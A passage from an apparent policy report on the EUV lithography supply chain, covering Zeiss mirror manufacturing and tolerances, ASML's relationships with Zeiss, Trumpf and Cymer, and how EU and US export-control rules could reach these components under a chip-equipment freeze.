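The real chain has ten or eleven reflections. *Past, Present and Future ZEISS EUV Optics* (Bihr, Gräupner and colleagues, 2022) traces the light from the collector to two illuminator mirrors, each made up of many small facets, then to the mask and through the projection optics. A standard EUV scanner has six projection mirrors, which brings the total to ten. The paper's drawing is simplified, so there may be an eleventh.

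Kaiser gives the reflectivity of Zeiss's coatings as more than 67%. The collector reflects much less, 41% in ASML's power budget for the 250 W source. After one reflection at 41% and nine at 67%, 1.1% of the light is left, about half of what you would calculate from the round figures.

Poor reflectivity slows a scanner down but doesn't stop it from printing. Ten mirrors that each reflect 60% of the light would deliver about a third as much as ten that each reflect 67%, and a state that badly wanted EUV chips might accept the slower printing.

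High reflectivity is also the part of the problem that researchers solved first, and Zeiss wasn't alone in solving it. In slides from 2004, Peter Kürz, who took charge of Zeiss's EUV programme in 1999, reported a reflectivity of 69.5% at a wavelength of 13.0 nm. Zeiss had developed the coating process with FOM Rijnhuizen, a Dutch research institute. A year later, Zeiss showed that both partners had coated a complete set of mirrors for ASML's first EUV prototype. The Livermore chapter reports 70%. Fraunhofer, the German network of applied research institutes, can coat mirrors up to 660 mm across to almost 70% reflectivity. One of its institutes developed collector coatings under a contract from Cymer, according to Fraunhofer IOF's *Collector Mirrors for EUV lithography*.

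### How accurate the shape must be

A longer exposure can't make up for an error in a mirror's shape. The image is sharp only if light that takes different routes through the optics arrives in step. Where a mirror's surface is too low, the light travels the extra distance twice, once on the way down and once on the way back, so the error in its path length is twice the error in the surface.

Optical engineers often use a rule called Maréchal's criterion, which limits the total wavefront error to one fourteenth of the wavelength. At that level the brightest point of the image keeps about 80% of its ideal brightness. Errors here are root-mean-square (rms) values, a type of average that gives large deviations extra weight. Soufli and colleagues work out what the rule means for six mirrors:

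1. The total allowed error is 13.5 / 14, or 0.96 nm.
2. Independent errors partly cancel, so each mirror's share is the total divided by the square root of six, or 0.39 nm.
3. Reflection doubles the surface error, so the surface itself may deviate by half of that, or about 0.2 nm.

Chipmakers need more accurate mirrors than this, because a scanner has to stay in focus over a useful range of depths, not just at one. Soufli and colleagues cite a limit of one fiftieth of the wavelength, which leaves about 0.06 nm per surface, more than three times tighter. They also warn that six mirrors are too few to count on their errors cancelling. If all six were slightly egg-shaped in the same direction, their errors would add directly, and the limit for each surface would fall to about 0.02 nm.

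Lens surfaces can have much larger errors than mirrors. An error on a lens surface changes the light's path by only a little over half the error's height, because light travels through glass at about two thirds of its speed in air. An error on a mirror changes the path by twice its height, and the wavelength of EUV is 14 times shorter than that of DUV. Together, these differences make the tolerance on an EUV mirror roughly 50 times tighter than on a surface in a DUV lens, if both systems have the same number of surfaces. DUV lenses have dozens of surfaces, which average out local flaws better than six mirrors do.

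Kaiser's slides show how Zeiss approached the required accuracy over four generations of optics. The figures are in picometres (pm), thousandths of a nanometre:

| Optics | Shape error | Mid-scale roughness | Fine roughness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Micro Exposure Tool (research) | 350 pm | 250 pm | 300 pm |
| Alpha Demo Tool (first prototype) | 250 pm | 200 pm | 250 pm |
| NXE:3100 (development scanner) | 140 pm | 130 pm | 150 pm |
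| NXE:3300 and 3400 (production) | under 50 pm | under 80 pm | under 100 pm |

The columns describe errors of different widths, which do different kinds of damage. Shape errors blur or displace the image. Soufli and colleagues give the example of a ripple 0.15 nm high and 1 cm from crest to crest, on a mirror half a metre from the wafer. It would shift light by 45 nm, more than three times the width of the finest line a standard EUV scanner prints. Mid-scale roughness, with bumps between about a micrometre and a millimetre wide, scatters light into parts of the pattern that should stay dark. Fine roughness scatters light out of the image.

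A silicon atom is about 210 pm across, so the shape error on a production mirror is less than a quarter of an atom's width. The error can be smaller than an atom because shape is the average height over patches that contain enormous numbers of atoms.

Zeiss says that if one of its mirrors were the size of Germany, its largest deviation would be 0.1 mm high. Kaiser bases the comparison on a mirror 450 mm wide and a country 850 km long, and at that scale the mirror's average deviation of 50 pm becomes about 0.1 mm. The highest bump would be several times higher, so the 1 mm that ASML gives in the same comparison may be more accurate for the tallest peak. On the same scale, according to Bihr and colleagues, a space telescope's mirror would have bumps of 2 cm and a household mirror bumps of 5 m.

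### From glass to finished mirror

Each mirror starts as a block of material that barely changes size with temperature. The mirrors absorb at least 30% of the light that reaches them, which heats them, and they sit in a vacuum, where there is no air to carry the heat away. A 5 cm thick piece of ordinary laboratory glass gets 1.6 nm thicker when it warms by a hundredth of a degree, so uneven warming would distort it. Soufli and colleagues show polished samples of Zerodur, a glass-ceramic with almost no thermal expansion.

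Machines first grind the block to roughly the right curve. This curve departs from a sphere, which makes it harder to polish than a spherical one. In the six-mirror designs from the Livermore chapter, the departure is up to about 17 micrometres, more than 300,000 times the error allowed in a production mirror. Polishers therefore have to remove material patch by patch with tools smaller than the mirror. Small tools follow steep curves better but tend to leave ripples, which become the mid-scale roughness that scatters light.

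Zeiss polishes the mirrors with robots. An ion beam then corrects the surface by knocking atoms off wherever it is too high, removing more the longer it stays in one place. Unlike a polishing tool, the beam doesn't press on the glass. Technicians repeatedly measure and correct the surface. *High NA EUV optics preparing lithography for the next big step* (Gräupner, Kürz and colleagues, 2021) shows one mirror going through several rounds of this. Another mirror had a roughness of between 42 and 61 pm after polishing, though this was measured only at sample spots.

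Coating comes next, and it can ruin a good surface. A 0.2% thickness error in a 280 nm stack is about 0.6 nm, more than ten times the shape tolerance. Such an error is tolerable only if it varies so smoothly across the mirror that moving the mirror slightly can compensate for it. Stress in the layers can also bend the glass. The coating hides little of the roughness left by polishing. In the process that Soufli and colleagues know best, it smooths out bumps narrower than about 50 nm and reproduces wider ones in every layer. A top layer protects against oxidation.

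Technicians then glue the mirrors into mounts, build the mounts into modules and fit the modules into a frame. A second frame holds the sensors that track each mirror's position. In a high-NA system, the controls must keep a mirror's tilt steady to within 0.1 billionths of a radian, roughly the angle a golf ball on the Moon spans when seen from Earth. That much tilt moves the image by about 0.2 nm at a distance of one metre.

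Alignment can make a mirror usable even if it fails its specification. In 2000, an American research programme completed the Engineering Test Stand, an early EUV machine with four projection mirrors. One mirror had a shape error of 0.35 nm instead of the intended 0.25 nm. Simulations showed that the flaw would distort the whole image evenly and that alignment would remove the distortion, so the team left the mirror as it was. Manufacturers learn which errors matter by building complete systems, and this knowledge can help them avoid another round of polishing.

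Zeiss doesn't publish a production time for its standard mirrors. In World of Photonics' 2020 interview *Hitting a golf ball on the moon*, Kürz said that one mirror of the next generation, now called high-NA, took more than a year to make.

### Measuring the mirrors

Polishers can only remove errors that can be measured. The standard instrument is an interferometer, which splits a beam of light, reflects one half off the mirror and compares it with the other half. The two halves form bright bands where they arrive in step and dark bands where they are out of step. With a common red laser, neighboring bright bands mark a height difference of 316 nm. To detect an error of 30 pm, the instrument must locate a band to within a ten-thousandth of the spacing between bands.

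The comparison also needs a reference at least as accurate as the mirror, because an error in the reference looks like an error in the mirror. Light spreading from a tiny opening forms an almost perfect sphere, so the Livermore laboratory used that as its reference. But EUV mirrors aren't spherical. Where a surface departs steeply from a sphere, the bands crowd together, and Soufli and colleagues say that accuracy breaks down once a band covers fewer than about four pixels of the camera. Extra optics can spread the bands out again, but any errors in those optics enter the measurement too.

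Zeiss measures its high-NA mirrors in a vacuum because even still air can distort the measurements. When a metre of air warms by a thousandth of a degree, the optical path through it changes by about 1 nm, some 30 times the tolerance for the newest mirrors. Zeiss calls the vacuum chamber, which is 5 metres by 10, the most complex machine it has ever built. It has more than 100,000 parts, more than the high-NA optics themselves, and weighs more than 150 tons, about eight times as much as the optics.

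Zeiss couldn't buy this equipment. "That kind of measurement technology didn't exist," Kürz said in Wiley Industry News' *High-NA-EUV for global microchip production*, so Zeiss developed it with ASML at the same time as the optics. Similarly, for the first prototype, Zeiss's slides from the 2003 EUVL Symposium show its first interferometers, precise to 70 pm, in operation as mirror production began. In February 2024 Zeiss took over one of its suppliers of measuring machines, a Philips engineering site in Aachen with about 40 staff, according to ZEISS.

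A newcomer would have to build such instruments before it could make a usable mirror. It could skip some of the work by assembling a full set of mirrors and examining the image, but the image combines the errors of all the mirrors, so it is hard to tell which one to correct. The Livermore instrument shows that another institution can build accurate measuring equipment. But it measured mirrors with errors of about 0.25 nm, and today's mirrors are larger and have tolerances five to eight times tighter.

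### The high-NA optics

High-NA mirrors have to catch a much wider cone of light than standard ones. They are therefore larger, and the larger surfaces must also be more accurate. According to Tom's Hardware's *Zeiss expands German site that caps ASML's EUV scanner output*, a single high-NA mirror weighs several hundred kilograms, about ten times as much as one in a standard scanner. The table combines figures from Kaiser, Gräupner and colleagues, and ZEISS's *High-NA-EUV*:

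| | Standard EUV | High-NA EUV |
|---|---|---|
| Numerical aperture | 0.33 | 0.55 |
| Illuminator | 15,000 parts, 1.5 tons | about 25,000 parts, over 6 tons |
| Projection optics | about 20,000 parts, 2 tons | over 40,000 parts, about 12 tons |
| Shape error per mirror | under 50 pm | under 30 pm |

The wider cone also causes a problem at the mask. The mask reflects light, so the incoming and outgoing cones must sit side by side without overlapping. Each cone therefore has to lean by at least half its width, so its steepest rays arrive at an angle equal to its full width. If high-NA optics shrank the mask's pattern to a quarter of its size, as standard optics do, those rays would hit the mask at about 16 degrees. Bihr and colleagues put the practical limit at about 10 degrees, because at steeper angles the raised pattern on the mask casts shadows and the coating reflects less.

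Zeiss and ASML solved this by shrinking the image eightfold in the scanning direction and fourfold in the other. This narrows the cone of light at the mask in the critical direction, so the steepest rays arrive at about 8 degrees. But a mask of the usual size then covers only half as much of the wafer in each exposure. Some mirrors are also no longer rotationally symmetric, which makes them harder to polish and measure.

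Zeiss's first high-NA mirrors met their final specification by June 2022, and the company delivered the first complete optics in 2023. Tom's Hardware reports that in July 2026 Intel became the first company to ship logic chips made in high volume with high-NA scanners, ahead of ASML's 2027 date for volume production. Slides from ZEISS (2024) show that Zeiss is already studying apertures of 0.75 and above.

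### Why there is no second supplier

In 2000 Zeiss wasn't the only possible source of EUV mirrors. Soufli and colleagues credit the glass for the Engineering Test Stand to a manufacturer then called ASML Optics, and Livermore measured the surfaces. The finished machine met Maréchal's criterion over its full image field. Since then, Zeiss has improved accuracy by a further factor of five or more, on bigger mirrors and in regular production.

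Zeiss took a long time to develop EUV optics, even with a committed customer. It began the work in 1995 and had about a dozen people on it in 1999, when it agreed with ASML to build a prototype. The prototype's optics took more than six years, and Zeiss shipped the first optics from series production in 2012. By 2020 the work had created more than 2,300 jobs at the company. Zeiss has filed more than 1,500 patents on EUV, but they wouldn't stop a country willing to ignore them. Such a country would find it much harder to obtain the measuring machines and the staff who have tuned the process for two decades.

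Zeiss is the only supplier partly for commercial reasons. ASML needs only a few dozen sets of optics a year, and a second supplier would have to pay for its own polishing lines, coating machines and vacuum chambers to make a share of them. ASML's *Strategic report*, part of its 2025 annual report, says that EUV parts are so complex and specialised that buying them from several suppliers often makes no economic sense. The lack of a rival today is therefore weaker evidence than it first appears that no one else could make the mirrors. Because ASML is tied exclusively to Zeiss, no Western company has had much reason to try. Chinese laboratories do have a reason, and they are working on their own EUV mirrors.

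### How fast Zeiss can expand

Zeiss is enlarging its chip-optics company, Carl Zeiss SMT, whose capacity limits how many scanners ASML can build. ZEISS (2026) announced in July that it was adding about 25,000 square metres of production and related space at Oberkochen, its headquarters in southern Germany. Construction began in May 2022, and four years later staff moved into a new building containing offices. Further buildings are due to open in stages. Zeiss hasn't said how many more sets of optics the extra space will allow.

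According to Tom's Hardware, ASML plans to build about 65 standard EUV scanners in 2026 and about 30% more in 2027, and is considering another 30% increase in 2028. That would mean about 85 scanners in 2027 and 110 in 2028, each with its own set of Zeiss optics. ASML is also cutting the time it takes to build a scanner from about 22 weeks to 15 or 16, but faster assembly in Veldhoven won't help if the mirrors arrive late. Nieuws.nl's *Zeiss kan vraag aan* (2026), citing a Bloomberg interview, reports that Frank Rohmund, who runs Zeiss's chip business, is confident of meeting demand and says the company can expand further if necessary.

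ASML is helping to finance Zeiss SMT. At the end of 2025 it had €1.91 billion in outstanding loans to Zeiss SMT and had paid another €1.19 billion in advance for optics, Tom's Hardware reports. Its purchases from Zeiss SMT rose from €3.33 billion in 2023 to €4.41 billion in 2025.

ZEISS reports that its chip segment's revenue rose 23% to €5.055 billion in the year to September 2025, passing €5 billion for the first time. In the following half-year, the segment's revenue grew 6% to €2.612 billion, according to the company's June results (ZEISS 2026). These totals also include DUV optics and equipment for inspecting and repairing masks, so they overstate EUV revenue.

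Tom's Hardware describes Oberkochen and Wetzlar, a town north of Frankfurt, as the only places that can build ASML's optics. Zeiss says Wetzlar has made DUV optics for more than 20 years, and its slides show that high-NA mirrors are made, coated and measured in Oberkochen. A new factory in Wetzlar will have space for optics, coating and assembly, but Zeiss hasn't said whether the factory will serve DUV or EUV. For now, a fire or a government order at Oberkochen could halt the world's supply of new EUV optics.

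Money can't remove every delay at that site. Zeiss has to keep producing while it builds, and its measuring equipment is so sensitive that nearby digging or demolition can disturb it. New staff also need time to learn. The chip segment's workforce tripled in the seven years to about 2024. According to Zeiss, many of its opticians and technicians joined as apprentices and learned to polish lenses and mirrors by hand before moving on to machines.

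## Can these suppliers be controlled separately from ASML?

Governments could control all three suppliers separately from ASML. Germany could order Zeiss or Trumpf to stop deliveries without going through ASML, which runs neither company. ASML owns Cymer, but Cymer's factory is in San Diego, where the US government can give it orders directly. Separate rules would often add little, because nearly everything the suppliers make for EUV goes to ASML, and those parts would have no ordinary buyer if ASML stopped building scanners.

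### Who owns the suppliers

| Firm | Owner | ASML's stake | Sales to other scanner makers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zeiss SMT | Carl Zeiss AG, 75.1% | 24.9% | None, according to Zeiss |
| Trumpf | Leibinger family | None | None for the EUV drive laser |
| Cymer | ASML | 100% | DUV light sources only |

ASML bought into Zeiss SMT to get the high-NA optics built. In November 2016, it agreed to pay €1 billion for 24.9% of the company and to contribute about €760 million more over six years (ASML 2016). Evertiq (2016) divides the second sum into €220 million for research and development and €540 million for plant and other supply-chain investments. According to Semiconductor Digest's *ZEISS and ASML strengthen partnership for next generation of EUV lithography*, Zeiss SMT was to remain fully integrated in the Zeiss group. The deal also needed approval outside Europe, and ASML (2017) reported that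 the German and South Korean competition authorities and China's Ministry of Commerce had cleared it.

ASML's stake in Zeiss SMT gives it influence but not control. ASML (2025) states in its accounts that substantially all of Zeiss SMT's activities involve ASML or are done on its behalf. Yet ASML lacks the power to direct the activities that matter most to Zeiss SMT's finances. That leaves the power with the parent company, Carl Zeiss AG, whose only shareholder is Germany's Carl Zeiss Foundation. Neither Zeiss SMT nor Carl Zeiss AG is listed on a stock exchange, so nobody can take control of the optics by buying shares on the market.

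A framework agreement from 2021, which the two companies revised in May 2025, sets out how they work together:

- Both companies must approve certain investments in the lithography business, as well as the requirements for everything Zeiss SMT supplies.
- The prices ASML pays depend on how well both companies do that year.
- If Zeiss SMT's cash flow falls below an agreed floor, ASML can have to pay for more of its optics in advance.
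- If Zeiss SMT's investments exceed certain thresholds, ASML lends it the money. Under the 2025 terms these loans are interest-free, repayments start after three years, and their size depends on Zeiss SMT's revenue. Carl Zeiss AG guarantees the loans.

At the end of 2025, ASML's stake in Zeiss SMT and its loans and advance payments to the company totaled €3.9 billion. Zeiss SMT depends just as heavily on ASML, whose purchases of €4.41 billion in 2025 equal about 87% of the revenue Zeiss reported for its chip segment in the year to September. The two periods differ by three months, so the true share may be a little higher or lower. Shortages at Zeiss have also held ASML back, both when chipmakers first ordered EUV scanners in volume and during the pandemic chip boom (Van Gerven, 2026, *Zeiss dismisses bottleneck concerns*).

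Trumpf depends on ASML much less. Frontier | Winston puts Trumpf's EUV sales at €724 million in the year to June 2025, about a sixth of the group's total. Losing those sales would still hurt, because Trumpf's operating profit fell from €501 million to €59 million that year. Three Leibinger siblings own about 85% of the company directly, and family holding companies own the rest. The last outside investor sold its shares in 2003.

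Cymer has no such independence. ASML owns all of it through a Nevada company called Cymer, LLC and sister companies in the Netherlands and Asia, including one in Shanghai.

### What the US required when ASML bought Cymer

The purchase needed approval from the Committee on Foreign Investment in the United States (CFIUS), which reviews foreign takeovers of American firms for national security risks. CFIUS approved it on 3 January 2013, according to MLex's *SEC Filing* (2013). The Justice Department, which was reviewing the deal under antitrust law, had asked for more information in December. ASML (2013) announced the antitrust clearance in April.

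When ASML (2013) announced in May that Japan had approved its purchase of Cymer, it repeated three commitments from the original deal announcement. ASML would manage Cymer as an independent unit for commercial sales and service. Cymer would keep supplying every maker of lithography machines on fair, reasonable and non-discriminatory terms. Buyers of ASML's scanners could still choose another company's light source. These commitments protected ASML's competitors and customers. If they still apply, they commit Cymer to selling more widely than a freeze would allow, though a US government order would override them.

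The same announcement lists the US approvals without mentioning any conditions. Conditions may still exist, because CFIUS reviews are confidential and companies often don't publish what they agree to. In its 2025 report, ASML says national security regulators have imposed conditions on its acquisitions, but doesn't say which ones.

At least one earlier purchase had such conditions. In 2001 ASML bought Silicon Valley Group, the last American maker of lithography machines. CFIUS approved the purchase only after reaching an agreement about a subsidiary, Tinsley Laboratories, which made precision optics and employed about 120 people. ASML promised to try to sell Tinsley to an American company within six months, and to accept strict conditions if it couldn't find a buyer. So the US was willing to treat an optics supplier separately from the scanner maker that owned it. Whether the US reserved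 any similar power over Cymer isn't public.

### What a halt at ASML already stops

TNW's *China’s answer to ASML runs on Zeiss lenses, Financial Times reports* quotes Zeiss as saying it sells lithography optics only to ASML. ASML's accounts also describe ASML as Zeiss SMT's only customer for complete sets of scanner optics. Zeiss calls its EUV optics unique to ASML, and Trumpf calls its EUV partnership exclusive. ASML owns Cymer and uses Cymer's EUV source in its machines.

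If a rule stopped ASML from shipping EUV scanners and everyone complied, a second rule forbidding Zeiss to deliver mirrors would prevent almost nothing, because no other company makes scanners that could use them. The same is true if the first rule applies to Zeiss, since ASML can't finish a scanner without mirrors. A second rule on the same flow of goods matters only when the first fails or doesn't apply.

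Controlling the suppliers separately would matter if ASML or the Dutch government stopped upholding the freeze, if someone else built an EUV scanner, or if a government wanted to limit the scanners already in use.

### If ASML or the Netherlands gives way

If a new Dutch government let ASML resume sales, ASML could finish the scanners for which it already had optics and lasers, but would then need more from Germany. A German government that still supported the freeze could stop those deliveries at Oberkochen. ASML has no other source of optics and cannot overrule Zeiss's parent company.

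Trumpf would work almost as well for this purpose. ASML no longer keeps the large team that once connected Trumpf's laser modules. To replace the laser, it would have to rebuild that team and find someone to make the amplifiers.

But Zeiss and Trumpf are both in Germany, so although controlling both protects against a failure at one of them, the German government could still change its mind about both. A rule at Cymer would bring in a second government, the United States, though Cymer is the easiest of the three for ASML to work around. ASML owns the designs and employs the engineers, so it could try to move production of the light source to the Netherlands. Some of the work may already happen there, since Frontier | Winston's profile of Trumpf includes a photograph of a source's main module in ASML's clean room in Veldhoven. US restrictions on transferring the technology would make such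 a move harder. Even without them, a new production line would take time to match the reliability that Cymer took years to reach in San Diego.

### If someone else builds a scanner

Zeiss's exclusive arrangement with ASML already keeps its mirrors from ASML's competitors without government enforcement. A freeze could weaken that arrangement. If ASML stopped buying EUV optics, Zeiss SMT would lose much of its income but still have its vacuum chambers, trained polishers and debts. Unlike today, it would have a reason to look for another customer. A legal ban on selling EUV optics to anyone would replace the arrangement once Zeiss no longer earned money from it.

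ASML's financing would delay the problem. Repayments on its newer loans to Zeiss SMT shrink when Zeiss SMT's revenue falls, and its advance payments help support Zeiss SMT's cash flow. ASML could probably afford this for a while if the freeze still let it maintain existing machines, because service and upgrades brought in €8.2 billion in 2025, a quarter of its sales.

Exclusivity also covers only the first sale. According to TNW's summary of a *Financial Times* investigation, a new DUV scanner from the Shanghai firm Yuliangsheng uses Zeiss projection lenses, although Zeiss sells none to the company. People in the industry told the newspaper that such lenses were available second-hand in China. The report relies on two unnamed people, and TNW hadn't verified it. If it is right, Yuliangsheng has obtained the hardest part of a rival scanner without Zeiss's consent. DUV lenses have been in circulation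 for decades, but far fewer EUV mirrors exist, and a set from one scanner design would be difficult to fit into another.

Restricting Cymer alone would do little to limit the supply of DUV light sources. Cymer shares that market with Gigaphoton of Japan, according to TNW, so a scanner builder that Cymer refused could buy from Gigaphoton unless Japan applied the same rule.

### If a government wants to limit existing scanners

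Unlike a ban on new scanners, a ban on spare parts would affect scanners already in use. Each of the three suppliers makes parts of the light source that need maintenance or replacement, such as Zeiss's collector, Cymer's droplet generator and the modules of Trumpf's laser. How quickly a ban would affect factories depends on their stocks of spares and how long each part lasts.

The suppliers are hardest to control separately from ASML when it comes to spare parts, because ASML's own engineers service most EUV machines. A government that trusted ASML could tell it to stop supplying spares. A rule for Zeiss or Trumpf would be useful mainly if ASML refused, or if a chipmaker tried to buy from the suppliers directly.

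Governments have so far watched parts less closely than whole machines. Tom's Hardware's *ASML under fire for selling DUV equipment to Chinese firm* covers a dispute over older equipment that ASML sold to a Chinese company with military ties. Judith Huismans, a China specialist at RAND Europe, said the Dutch government had no control over the export of the parts involved, and suggested that governments consider controlling parts as well.

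### Suppliers to the suppliers

Judging from three inputs, the firms that supply Zeiss and Trumpf are probably not better places to enforce a freeze than Zeiss and Trumpf themselves, though in principle one could be.

At least three companies sell the kind of low-expansion material that EUV mirrors are made of: Schott in Germany (Zerodur), Corning in the United States (ULE glass) and Ohara in Japan (Clearceram). Zeiss could substitute one material for another, but switching would take time because each polishes differently and Zeiss would have to test the new one again under the coating. The Carl Zeiss Foundation owns both Schott and Zeiss, so a rule at Schott would hardly be independent of one at Zeiss.

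The diamond windows in Trumpf's laser amplifiers come from II-VI, now called Coherent, which expanded its production for Trumpf in 2018. Element Six, part of the De Beers group, grows optical diamond by the same general process. Trumpf would have to check that another firm's windows survived tens of kilowatts of infrared light, but it wouldn't need new technology.

Some inputs come from China. TNW reports that Castech, a Chinese maker of optical crystals for lasers, has disclosed both ASML and Huawei as customers. In 2022 Castech spun out a precision-optics firm, Fujian Zhiqi Photonics, and a year later a Huawei-backed fund bought 37% of it for about $15 million. Huawei hopes Zhiqi's lenses will eventually replace Zeiss's in Chinese scanners. A supplier like Castech can't serve as an enforcement point unless China takes part in the freeze, and China could instead use it as leverage against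 the freeze.

These inputs also have many other uses. Telescope makers buy Zerodur, and other industrial lasers need diamond windows. An inspector at Schott would have to work out which Zerodur blocks were meant for EUV mirrors, whereas the finished mirrors at Zeiss are unmistakable.

Frontier | Winston reports that ASML has exactly one qualified supplier for each of its hardest parts. "Qualified" means only that ASML has tested and approved the supplier, so other companies might be able to learn to make the part. ASML calls its policy "single sourcing, dual competence", which suggests that it tries to avoid leaving all the knowledge with one company.

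Customers have sometimes bought suppliers whose skills are scarce. Zeiss took over the Philips site in Aachen that made some of its measuring machines. ASML bought Cymer and later the optics maker Berliner Glas. Berliner Glas is now called ASML Berlin. It has refocused on the chip industry and has worked as a contract manufacturer for ASML in the Netherlands since December 2021. Such takeovers move the hardest knowledge towards Zeiss and ASML, and leave the remaining suppliers providing inputs that are easier to replace.

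### Resists, mask blanks and mask inspection

Chip factories that use EUV also depend on several products that never pass through ASML. Most come from Japan. The shares below are approximate:

| Input | Main makers | Share of the EUV market |
|---|---|---|
| Photoresist | JSR, Tokyo Ohka Kogyo, Shin-Etsu, Fujifilm | Roughly 90% together |
| Mask blanks (coated plates that become masks) | Hoya, AGC | Nearly all |
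| Mask inspection with EUV light | Lasertec | Nearly all |
| Machines that apply and develop resist | Tokyo Electron | Nearly all |

Lasertec is a weaker enforcement point than Zeiss, despite a comparable market share. An EUV scanner can't print anything without Zeiss's mirrors, but a factory can keep working without Lasertec's tool for inspecting patterned masks. Chipmakers began producing chips with EUV before that tool went on sale in 2019. They checked masks with other kinds of light or with electron beams, or printed test wafers and looked for repeated defects, though these methods are slower or miss more defects.

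Mask blanks are harder to replace because their reflective coating must have almost no defects. But a finished mask can print the same chip on many thousands of wafers, so withholding blanks would mostly block new chip designs. Factories could keep making the AI chips they already had masks for.

Resist is the opposite case, because every wafer uses some and it can't be stored for long. In July 2019 Japan began requiring a separate licence for each export of EUV resist to South Korea. Samsung reportedly found other supplies in Belgium, Japan granted the first licences within weeks, and South Korean chip production didn't stop. Japan never imposed a full ban, so the episode doesn't show what one would do. The licensing rule prompted South Korea to develop its own resist, and by 2022 Samsung was reportedly using some from a local firm, Dongjin Semichem.

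A rule on resist could also cover the DUV route. James (2026), in *Shanghai Aishengna named as the maker of China's first domestic immersion DUV*, puts Chinese suppliers' share of the resist for immersion DUV at under 1%. Japan's government matters most for both kinds of resist. It also has direct influence over JSR, one of the main producers, because a state-backed fund bought the company in 2024.

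## Which laws already reach the parts?

Export laws in Europe and the United States already cover parts of EUV scanners as well as whole machines. Zeiss would need a German licence to sell an EUV mirror to a Chinese factory, but it needs none to send the same mirror from Oberkochen to ASML in Veldhoven, because goods of this kind move freely within the EU. The laws restrict which countries and companies may have the parts, but not how many a permitted buyer may have.

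### How export control reaches a component

An export control list describes goods by their technical properties, and an exporter needs a licence for goods that match a description. After describing a machine, most lists add its "specially designed" components, a standard phrase that can bring a part under the machine's entry even if no entry describes the part itself.

EU law doesn't define "specially designed", but US law has a two-step test for it. The first step covers any part made for use in a listed machine. The second exempts ordinary parts, such as screws, and parts that do the same job in an unlisted product already in production. An EUV mirror has no ordinary use, so it would count as specially designed. A diamond window that also fits an industrial cutting laser might be exempt.

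Catch-all rules cover goods that are not on any control list. Under the EU's 2021 regulation on dual-use goods (those with both civilian and military uses), the authorities can require an export licence for any item that may help make weapons of mass destruction, or that may have a military use in a country under an arms embargo. An exporter that knows of such a use must report it.

The lists also control know-how, so sending someone the drawings for a listed machine, or teaching them to build one, needs a licence just as shipping the machine does. An exception covers the minimum information needed to install, run and repair a machine whose export a government has already approved.

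European law is weakest on servicing. The EU regulation requires a licence for technical assistance only when it supports one of the military uses in the catch-all rule, although a spare part that counts as a specially designed component still needs its own licence. US law goes further. Since October 2022, American citizens and residents have needed a licence to support advanced chip production in China, whoever employs them. ASML responded by telling its American staff to stop serving customers there.

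### What the lists say about EUV

These lists all draw on the Wassenaar Arrangement, a group of 42 states that agree on which dual-use goods to control. Its list has no legal force until members write it into their own law. Germany, the Netherlands, the US and Russia are members, but China is not.

| List | Entry | What it covers |
|---|---|---|
| Wassenaar | 3.B.1.f | Scanners with "a light source wavelength shorter than 193 nm", plus specially designed components |
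| EU dual-use list | 3B001.f | The same, in nearly the same words, and binding on every member state |
| German national list | No separate EUV entry | Additions in July 2024 included quantum computers and electron microscopes for examining chips |
| Dutch national list | Regulation of 2023, extended in 2024 | Immersion DUV scanners, and pellicles (thin films that keep dust off EUV masks) |
| US Commerce Control List | 3B001.f | EUV scanners, the better immersion DUV scanners, and specially designed components |

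Every EUV scanner meets the first description, so Germany and the Netherlands didn't need a national entry for it. The EU list also puts the scanners' optics under 3B001. A note in its entry for large aspheric mirrors and lenses refers readers there for any that are specially designed for lithography equipment.

Wassenaar also controls scanners that can print features of 45 nm or less, which it calculates with the Rayleigh formula and a k1 of 0.35. For an immersion DUV scanner that gives 193 × 0.35 / 1.35, or 50 nm, just outside the limit, so the Dutch needed a national entry. Their regulation uses a k1 of 0.25, the physical minimum, which gives 36 nm. Wassenaar can't easily correct its k1 because it decides by consensus, and relations with Russia have blocked most changes since 2022. National lists and a larger EU list have filled some of the gap.

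### How US law reaches goods made abroad

US export rules apply to anything made in the United States, wherever it is now. They can also apply to foreign-made goods because of what the goods contain or how they were made.

The content rule, which lawyers call *de minimis*, covers a foreign product if controlled US parts make up more than a set share of its value. For most goods going to China the share is 25%. Only parts that would themselves need a US licence to go to that country count:

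US share = value of controlled US parts / value of the finished product

An EUV scanner sold for €180 million would exceed the limit if it contained more than €45 million of such parts. Reuters reported in January 2020 that the US Commerce Department had audited an ASML machine and found that these parts made up less than 25% of its value. The US pressed the Dutch government instead, and the Dutch let ASML's licence to ship an EUV scanner to China lapse. The US has since lowered the limit to zero for some immersion DUV scanners.

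The foreign direct product rule can cover a foreign product with no US parts if it was made directly from US technology or software, or in a factory whose main equipment was. In December 2024 the US extended the rule to a range of chipmaking equipment bound for China, but exempted exports from 33 countries, including the Netherlands, Germany and Japan. The US has therefore claimed authority over such machines without using it against the countries that make the most important ones.

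### A mirror, a laser and a light source

Zeiss needs no export licence under EU law to send a finished EUV mirror from Oberkochen to ASML. It does need a licence from Germany's export office, BAFA, to send one directly to China or Taiwan.

The US has very little legal basis for controlling this mirror. If Zeiss made it from Schott's Zerodur, it may contain no American material. Corning's ULE glass would add some, but hardly enough to reach the threshold of a quarter of the mirror's value, since the mirror takes months to polish. The direct product rule would apply only if the polishing, coating or measuring used American technology, and Zeiss developed the crucial measuring machines itself, with ASML. US officials could still argue that the rule applies because of American software in the robots or American chips in the instruments, but they would first have to remove the exemption for Germany.

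Trumpf's drive laser is easier to reach. European law covers it twice, once as a component of a listed scanner and again under a separate entry for powerful carbon dioxide lasers. For lasers with short pulses, that entry starts at an average power of 2.5 kW, and Trumpf's laser is rated at 40 kW. American companies have supplied its seed lasers and diamond windows, and its controls contain many chips, most of them presumably designed with American software. The US parts probably make up far less than 25% of the laser's value, so the current content rule wouldn't cover it, but a stricter one would.

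US rules apply directly to Cymer's light source because Cymer builds it in San Diego, and they follow it to Veldhoven and from there to any chip factory. ASML would need a US licence as well as a Dutch one to send a Cymer droplet generator from a Dutch warehouse to China as a spare. Once the source is part of a finished scanner, it counts only as US content in a foreign product, and the 25% test applies to the whole machine. The US therefore has a stronger claim to control a source shipped separately than a scanner that contains one. If ASML moved production of the source to the Netherlands, it would need US approval to export any designs on the control list, and sources built from those designs could still be direct products of US technology.

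American authority is thus strongest over the light source and weakest over the bare mirror. A rule that relies on Zeiss needs Germany's cooperation unless Congress changes the law.

### The MATCH Act

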